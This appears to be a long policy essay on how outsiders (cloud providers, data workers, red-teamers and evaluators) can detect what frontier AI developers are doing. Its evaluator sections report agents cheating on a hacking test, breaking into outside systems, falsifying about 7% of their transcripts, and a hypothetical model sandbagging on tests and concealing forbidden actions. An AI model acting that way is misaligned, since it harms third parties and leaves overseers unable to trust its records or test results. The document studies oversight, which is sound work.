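*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic divides its work among several clouds, so each supplier's records give only a minimum for its total computing. If a developer split 10^26 operations equally among three providers, each would see about 3 × 10^25, and none would see that the developer had crossed the threshold. No one would have concealed anything, and using several clouds is too common to be grounds for suspicion.

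The biggest training runs may be easier to see than this suggests. Their chips have to exchange results every second and work best close together, so one provider will often host most of a run. A developer's total computing use is harder to judge when it runs many medium-sized jobs, which together might amount to a major research programme.

A provider may also have trouble working out from its own records how much computing one customer uses. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the jobs of many apparently separate cloud customers could all belong to one actor. They assume the worst because they are writing about governments that might deliberately break a treaty, but ordinary companies also buy through subsidiaries and resellers. To get a reliable total, someone would have to collect records from every large provider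 and know which accounts belong to the same customer.

### Rules that would make providers report

Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute providers could play a similar role for AI by keeping records for governments, verifying what customers are doing and, in some cases, helping to enforce the rules. It also argues that providers already have much of the necessary information in their billing and technical systems.

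Two American proposals from that year included parts of this idea. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The Californian bill SB 1047 (*SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to ask whether they planned to train one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Its author, Scott Wiener, still thinks the veto was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

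The narrower law that followed, SB 53, regulates "frontier developers", as the National Law Review explains, and does not require their suppliers to report anything. New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also put their duties on developers. Under the EU rules, a developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the cloud company that hosted the training has no matching duty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. Officials in all three places therefore depend on the developer to tell them about a large training run, though it has the most to lose by doing so.

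Customers have good reasons to object to reporting by their suppliers. How many chips a company rents, and when, can reveal a product launch or a change of strategy. Many customers chose the cloud on the understanding that nobody would look at their work, and a hospital or a bank may be legally required to keep its data private. Requiring providers to inspect code would damage that trust and create new copies of valuable secrets that someone could steal.

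Cloud providers also have conflicting interests. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, for example, are also its investors and rivals. Such a provider would lose money as an investor and supplier if its report led a regulator to stop a project, but it might gain from the delay as a competitor. It would also have an excuse to study a rival's work. Banks seldom face this conflict because they don't usually compete with the customers they report.

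Both objections are strongest when a provider has to decide what looks suspicious. A fixed rule would largely remove the need for that judgement. Any provider whose customer passed a set number of chips and days would send a regulator the customer's name, the type and number of chips, and the dates, all of which it already needs for billing. The regulator could add up the reports for each customer, and competitors would not see them. The reports would not show whether a project was dangerous, but they would give officials a reason to question the developer. Without them, as Kwon and Casper observe, officials may never learn that a purely internal system exists.

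Suppliers' reports could also help outsiders check what developers publish about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and begins publishing how the company divides its computing between uses. Its cloud providers could confirm the total, but would have much more trouble confirming how much went to research on new models, which is the figure that matters most here.

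### What anyone can see from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Their builders need planning permission, a grid connection and sometimes permits for their own generators, and in many countries the records of these are public. Epoch AI combines such records with satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch's analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. They can then work out roughly how many chips the site could run.

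This tracking is a good measure of how fast capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Tracking also works in places where foreign inspectors would not be welcome. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Construction takes long enough that outsiders often learn about a site before its owner can use it.

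A satellite photograph can show that a building might hold 100,000 chips, but not who rents them or whether they are training a model. The five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Most AI data centres therefore have nothing to do with the most advanced models, and finding one tells an observer little. Electricity companies may know more than satellite photographs can show, though they have had no reason to pass it on. Large training runs cause swings in power big enough that grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

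### Projects that need few chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so as not to intrude on smaller work. Even at that size, an inspector would have to account for everything the known data centres are doing and make sure that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and power sensors could eventually help a great deal, but expect determined cheats to get round them until researchers have solved many technical problems. They treat satellite images as a weaker supplement. Methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, are closer to being ready for use.

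Smaller projects are much harder to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers could have worked out about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. Eight H100s could do that much work in about four days, and renting them would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars. Scher calls computing on this scale "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

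Turning an idea into a dangerous model takes far more computing, because many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher also notes, and researchers have to find out which ones work. A secret project therefore becomes harder to hide as it approaches a result. How much harder depends on how much computing the final model needs, which is why Kaplan's figures caused some alarm. The LessWrong user backslashN called them "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring chips. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in one such plan, so any pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less worried. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 to match it, which is roughly 30,000 H100s for three months. Matching the later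 Fable 5.2 would take more.

Nesov's reply is reasonable for a government or a new company that has to acquire its chips in secret, but it applies much less to a secret project at an established developer, which already has the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about two million H100s, so 30,000 would be 1.5% of that supplier's output for the quarter. A large developer could move that much computing from one project to another without ordering a chip, opening a building or visibly changing its electricity use. Its cloud providers would see the same customer renting the same machines. The evidence for such a project is mostly in the company's own records and in what people involved know, so Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert work, ahead of intelligence gathering and inspections.

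## What data workers can see

Data workers read the questions, answers and marking rules that developers use in post-training, but they often don't know whose model they are improving or how big the project is. A cloud provider, by contrast, can count a customer's chips but can't tell what the customer is teaching its model.

### From developer to worker

Most developers buy this work through other companies. Thousands of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini chatbot work for GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation of these raters in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. GlobalLogic's team of specialist "super raters" grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, and later layoffs left about 1,500 raters of all kinds. According to Futurism, another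 vendor, Surge AI, uses a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech to hire people to train Anthropic's Claude. Katya, the Mercor worker who knew her customer only as "the client", came to Mercor through a separate recruiting firm, so two companies separated her from the developer. Elon Musk's xAI employs its "tutors" directly.

One vendor often serves several rival developers. Mercor works for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*), and it now wants to work for Chinese developers too (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI signed up Google, Meta and OpenAI before Meta took a 49% stake in it. A vendor's managers can therefore see what kinds of data several developers are ordering, which few other people can, but they may not know why. A senior employee of one large data company complained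 that developers "want to keep us in the dark", and said that the vendor inevitably does the same to its workers.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked OpenAI material, gives the best recent description of what data workers see. It describes hundreds of contractors who pick tasks from a dashboard. Each task contains a real ChatGPT user's request, sometimes with the whole conversation and a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about that user. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers from the model. Contractors also have instruction guides and Slack channels. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the conversations for personal details, but admits the filter can miss some.

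Workers hired through vendors often get the same kind of material without the developer's name. Mercor lets its workers describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise to "a top AI lab". If they find out who the client is, they are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so worried about breaking this rule that they invent a second code name for a project that already has one. But contractors at Scale AI said the chatbot they were testing would sometimes name the client when asked, according to the New York Post (2025).

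Data workers have a much harder time finding out what happens to their finished work. One of Google's raters said, "We had no idea where it was going." Google says that ratings are one of many measurements of how well its systems are working and that they do not directly affect its models. If so, raters may believe they are training a model when they are testing it.

### What a worker could notice

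The pattern of a developer's data orders could reveal its aims. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They work until they have produced enough material for a batch, and then the vendor pauses the job while the developer checks whether the batch helped. The next order may be only for organic chemists, or for biologists. Someone who followed these orders for a year would have a fair idea of which skills the developer was trying to improve, but a chemist who worked on one batch would know only that someone wanted chemistry data.

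Workers may also notice that a model is getting better before the public does. Some vendors pay for "stumpers", questions that a client's model can't yet answer. One linguist used to produce three or four accepted sets of marking criteria a week. In late 2025 the linguist struggled to produce one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and Indigenous languages. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble. This gave the workers evidence of a new ability without access to the developer's test results, but they could not tell whether the model was unreleased or how it compared with others.

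Disturbing behaviour is easier to recognise. In May 2024, Google's new AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. One of the raters was not surprised, having seen the models produce "a lot of crazy stuff" that probably never reached the public. But finding bad answers is a rater's job, so a rater who sees a hundred of them may be watching the safeguards work, and won't know which ones the developer fixed.

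Finally, a worker can compare instructions with a developer's public promises, if the worker knows who the developer is and the instructions come from that developer. The second condition is easy to overlook. A leaked list set out which websites Surge AI's workers could and could not use for Claude. Anthropic said it knew nothing about the list, which Surge AI had reportedly written on its own (Tom's Guide, *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*).

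Data workers may never see some dangerous training. Software can check whether code runs, so a model can practise programming by trial and error with few human graders. It could probably get better at breaking into computers in much the same way. Data workers are better placed to notice training in subjects where a developer still needs an expert's judgement, which might include parts of chemistry and biology.

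### One task sheet, opposite purposes

Suppose a vendor hires a chemist for a project code-named Juniper. The chemist gets a task sheet with instructions to write fifteen questions, some naive and some expert, that someone trying to make a nerve agent might ask a chatbot. The chemist then reads two answers to each question and scores them against a checklist of correct steps.

The developer may be teaching its model to refuse, which requires realistic dangerous questions, including disguised ones, and knowledge of which answers would have helped. It may instead be measuring whether the model could assist a poisoner, to decide what safeguards to add before release. Or it may be building a separate program that blocks dangerous answers, which has to learn from examples of them. But the chemist would do the same work for a developer that wanted a model to be good at making nerve agents. That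 developer could use exactly the same questions and scores, and change a few lines of its training code to reward the high-scoring answers instead of penalising them.

An instruction to mark refusals down seems like better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the chemist may be working on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lets testers find out what the model can do. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand projects of this kind has a harmful purpose, and that 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the legitimate ones tell workers to mark refusals down. A chemist who receives that instruction should then put the chance of a harmful purpose at a little under 2%. That is about eighteen times higher than before the instruction, which is a good reason to ask a question but far from enough for an accusation.

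The chemist would learn more by staying on the project longer. A test needs a fairly stable set of questions, which the developer should keep out of training so that the model doesn't simply learn the answers. Training uses many batches, and the model improves between them. If Juniper's chemist stayed for six months and saw the answers get steadily closer to a working recipe, the innocent explanations would become harder to believe, though the answers would also improve if the model were getting smarter in general. Few data workers stay on one project long enough to see this.

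### What workers and leaks have revealed

The cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about offensive material, politics and privacy. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who rated Gemini's answers, noticed in February 2025 that the model could now repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first. In April GlobalLogic sent its raters new guidelines, under which repeating a user's hate speech, sexual material or lies no longer counted as a safety violation. Google told the Guardian that its hate speech policies had not changed. But in December 2024 it had published an exception for material, for example in art or education, whose benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Sawyer was right that her rules had loosened, but whether Google had broken a promise depended on how one interpreted that exception, which raters may never have seen.

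Workers at xAI could compare their instructions with Musk's well-known promise of a "maximum truth-seeking" chatbot. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a document that told tutors how to "spot bias" in political answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one spoke of "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". xAI did not comment. The document is good evidence of what the company asked for, but the workers' opinions are weaker evidence of the training's overall purpose, since each worker saw only part of it.

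In a more serious disclosure in September 2025, twelve current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material at work. Some said this included AI-generated images of child abuse, as Futurism's *Grok's Populi* recounts. Particle.news' *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material* adds that in 2024 xAI filed no reports of such AI-generated material with NCMEC, the US clearing house for these reports, though the workers may have seen it after 2024. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X, and sexualised pictures spread on a scale that one expert called unprecedented. This is the clearest case of data workers describing a problem before it did wide public harm. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* later reported that only two or three people had worked on xAI's safety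 team for most of 2025. The team's size would have made the data workers' accounts more alarming, but other people at the company held that information.

Workers who spoke out fared worst in Kenya. In February 2026, employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling videos from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses that showed people undressing, having sex or using the toilet. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta in early March, and Kenya's confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya (2026). American consumers sued. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama, which gave 1,108 employees six days' notice on 16 April. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had told it of any failure.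 Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement called the cancellation retaliation, and Meta has not answered that charge. Whatever the reason, other data workers could easily conclude that talking to a journalist may lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs.

The Project Lily leak also raised a privacy problem and prompted Anthropic to confirm to Cox that it too uses human reviewers. But a leak can support a developer's public account as well as undermine it, and the details about training in these documents were reassuring. OpenAI was asking contractors to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as a person, which is what its critics wanted.

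Carelessness and theft have exposed more about the content of training than any single worker has. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI kept confidential client documents in Google Docs that anyone could open. The documents described at least ten xAI projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through compromised open-source software. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hackers may have taken details of how leading developers train their models. Because a rival could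 use what leaks, developers have a sound reason to tell vendors and workers as little as possible.

No data worker in these cases revealed training in a weapons skill or the existence of a hidden model. The workers reported things they could recognise from one item on a screen, such as a slur or a naked stranger. They would need to know a chemistry project's purpose to recognise it as harmful, and they seldom do. Their silence about such projects is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

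### Why workers stay silent

Data workers think about the dangers of AI, and indifference does not seem to be their main difficulty. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They found that 74% worried that AI would help spread disinformation and 54% worried about surveillance. The sample is small, and people who answer a union's survey may be more critical than most.

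Non-disclosure agreements are the most obvious barrier. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning against agreements that Koebler (2026) calls "draconian" in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, thinks they mainly keep pay down, because workers who can't say what they have done can't ask for more. An agreement written for that purpose will also stop a chemist from asking a friend on another project whether the work there looks similar.

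Short contracts break up the groups in which workers might compare notes. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta with about 5,000 workers and removed them from its Slack. It then invited them to do the same job for 24% less in a new Slack, which had only two channels and didn't let them send each other direct messages. Mercor's moderators quickly deleted complaints from its official Reddit forum, so workers started two of their own. On Surge AI's platform, people often learn they have lost their job by logging in and finding no tasks. They call this "the dash of death". Nobody has to give them a reason, so someone who asked an awkward question the day before can't know whether that was why.

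Employers may also monitor data workers. Software on Mercor contractors' computers tracks their work to the second. Lawsuits allege that Mercor monitors the computers and passes the data to clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, though Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI was also accused of spying on its trainers. Anyone who wanted to keep a copy of a suspicious task sheet would have to assume that the vendor could see them do it.

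Many workers have neither the time nor the training to judge what they see. Google's raters had as little as ten or fifteen minutes for a task. Since December 2024 they have not been allowed to skip questions outside their expertise, and must rate the parts they understand and add a note about the rest. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A former teacher who has to rate an answer about virology probably won't notice if it is accurate enough to be dangerous.

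A worker who notices something has few people to tell. The Sama employees had no way to flag videos that they thought the glasses had recorded without consent. OpenAI's contractors have instructions to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", but this seems to mean worrying conversations, not worrying conduct by OpenAI. The developer's own safety staff could often settle a worker's doubts in minutes, because they can find out what the data is for. A developer could name one of them on every task sheet about weapons or hacking, and let workers write to that person without going through the vendor. This would catch honest mistakes, including rules that a vendor had invented, but not a developer that was prepared to lie.

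Kenya's privacy regulator could investigate the glasses, but it has no obvious role in judging whether an American company is training a dangerous model. To report such a model, a worker in Nairobi would have to find the right office in California or Brussels and persuade an official there, probably without being able to name the developer. Many data workers are also independent contractors, and laws that protect employees may not cover them.

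Some of the vendors' staff could spot dangerous development more easily than data workers can, since they know the clients' names and see successive orders. But only about half a dozen AI companies buy this kind of data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. A vendor that reported one of them would risk losing the others as well.

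## What red-teamers and outside evaluators can see

Red-teamers and outside evaluators have an advantage over suppliers and data workers because finding danger is their job and some may publish what they find. How much they find depends largely on what the developer shows them. Some use the same chatbot as the public, while a few now work in the developer's office.

### From the public chatbot to a desk in the office

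Anyone with an account can test a public product, though outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally. A patient tester can find questions that get past a product's safeguards, try them on a rival's model and publish the results without asking permission. But a chatbot usually comes with hidden instructions, and with filters that block some questions and answers. If it doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model couldn't answer, was trained to refuse, or wrote an answer that a filter blocked.

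Some testers get a model a few days before its release, while the developer still has time to add safeguards. A high score in such a short test is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, because the model has shown it. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, since the testers may not have learned how to get good work out of an unfamiliar model. They may also have tested an earlier snapshot than the one the developer releases.

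Testing a model with its safeguards off gives a better idea of what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's general-release models have safeguards against cyberattacks, so someone testing one of them might have seen much less. But a tester who has only the model without safeguards learns little about how well the safeguards work, and nothing about the training that produced the behaviour.

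Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by testing a model, such as how a company monitors its own agents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen of their questions. Reviewers can also find flaws in an argument without testing the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them.

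A reviewer of documents depends on the company having its facts right. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them in August while gathering material for METR, so METR's request helped expose the error before METR had read any files. Even a careful reviewer of the July account would have repeated the mistake. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

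A few evaluators have had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents, and found some. No one could have found these weaknesses by using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

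In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, the deepest that outside evaluators have had so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators in this position should be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff directly. They could still miss a project that few employees know about, because they would have to know whom to ask. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

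### A different specialist for each danger

Developers tend to hire different outsiders to evaluate different dangers. Anthropic, for example, works with METR on risk assessments, with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and with the consulting firm Accenture. This makes sense, since few people can judge both a virology protocol and a network attack, and the fewer people who see detailed results about pathogens, the better. But it means each specialist sees only part of the model's behaviour.

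Suppose a biology firm finds that a model can't guide a beginner through growing a virus. A second firm, hired to look for deception, finds that the same model sometimes does badly on purpose when a task looks like a test. This casts doubt on the first result, because the model may have failed the virus test on purpose too. If neither firm can read the other's report, the biology firm will go on believing its result.

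The same thing can happen with cyberattacks. One team might find that a model can break into a server when told to, and see no sign that it would do so unasked. The deception team might find that the model conceals forbidden actions, but never give it a server to attack. Each team could reasonably call its own finding manageable. A model that can do both is much more worrying, and the developer may be the only one that has both reports. The reports are even harder to compare if the teams received different snapshots of the model, or if only one team's copy had its safeguards removed.

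A developer could fix much of this by letting one trusted evaluator read all the specialists' reports. Accenture might suit this role, since its work for Anthropic will include red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. It is unclear whether Accenture will see the other evaluators' results. Anthropic says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to.

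### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

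The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After the three investigators raised questions in their first report about how the company had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI had them back for two more days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The extra time let them correct a mistake. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which kept turning up in the agents' messages, for a stage of some shared project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

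OpenAI decided which dates the evaluators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they had seven questions to answer. Their assignment did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

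This was too narrow to answer many of a regulator's questions. The investigators could describe what the agents did in those weeks, but not whether the earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI, how far the agents later got into the company's own systems, or whether the repairs would work. A company that chooses the dates can leave out the worst day, even if it means well. In OpenAI's defence, its own inquiry was unfinished, and three people could not have covered everything in six days. OpenAI also gave them more data when they asked. Because the three were free to publish the scope of their work, anyone can see what they did not examine.

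Within that scope, the investigators had more material than they could read, including over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 very long transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The data was missing a small part of the activity. The agents under investigation had also falsified some of the record by making small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

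Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on invitations probably faces the same pressure, but most don't mention it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. According to the redaction statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

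### What METR read at Anthropic

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of how much withheld material can matter, because METR compared what the public received with what the company had written for internal use.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. "Misalignment" here means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for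 confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who relied on that version would have been too reassured.

The report's section on automated research also differed between its public and private versions. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure the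 company was.

That omission mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), evaluators who had read the private report and a good deal of other internal data agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

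On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how fast Anthropic is now progressing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

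Readers can't check much of this, because METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A table lists the kinds of material they could not discuss, which Bot Mutiny summarises as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

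Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. But McCandlish considered the redacted material commercially sensitive and thought it might help rival companies speed up. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be dangerous too. The argument doesn't explain why a regulator with secure systems shouldn't see the details. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

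### How to read a redacted report

Cotra, one of the three who went to OpenAI, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this would let companies learn from each other's safety work and bring in scientists who have less to gain from going fast. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, since nobody can tell a thorough investigator from a lenient one by the verdict alone. Cotra told readers of the OpenAI investigation that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the November study of Anthropic were not given enough evidence for that to be true of them.

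Readers of that study can still see METR's estimate from test scores alone, which was that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on the hidden evidence, was about two. The hidden evidence therefore presumably didn't suggest a very different figure, but readers can't tell how much more confident it should make them.

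Experts can sometimes infer more from a redacted study. Cotra had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted text, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the published version and Anthropic's own policy that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

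A blacked-out passage may not be alarming. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Someone who saw all of it might be just as uncertain.

When evaluators state that a published account leaves out nothing important, they mean that it matches the private one in their opinion. They can't vouch for files the company never showed them, so their statement offers readers only limited reassurance. Redactions are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that admits no outside evaluators has no outside report to redact.

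### Auditors, and who pays them

In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that joined "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could apparently keep this promise to the US government by hiring a firm for a few days' testing and publishing nothing.

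The choice between auditors and evaluators also matters. An auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard, as accountants do. Cotra thinks AI developers are not ready for this. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and what companies say about it is too vague to confirm or refute. An auditor might therefore certify that a company had kept a promise that meant little. Cotra would first have evaluators investigate open questions, the way scientists do. Audits could still help with simpler matters, such as whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran.

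Funding can create conflicts of interest in both kinds of work. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. Accenture does take payment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so Accenture will have a strong interest in keeping its customer happy. Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team that studied Anthropic had turned down a job offer there. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

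### Contracts and legal risks

An evaluator's contract determines how much of what it learns can reach anyone else. Anthropic had a veto over the October review that would have let it block the report altogether, but did not use it. Its newer agreement with METR has no veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic"), but the company can still require some redactions. In its November work, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This right matters because a regulator who knows that important evidence exists, and roughly what kind, can ask for it.

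Many testers probably have weaker terms than METR. A typical non-disclosure agreement covers whatever the tester learns, so a freelance red-teamer who finds something frightening may be able to tell only the company that hired them. Telling anyone else could bring a lawsuit for breach of contract, and would very likely end the work. Even METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

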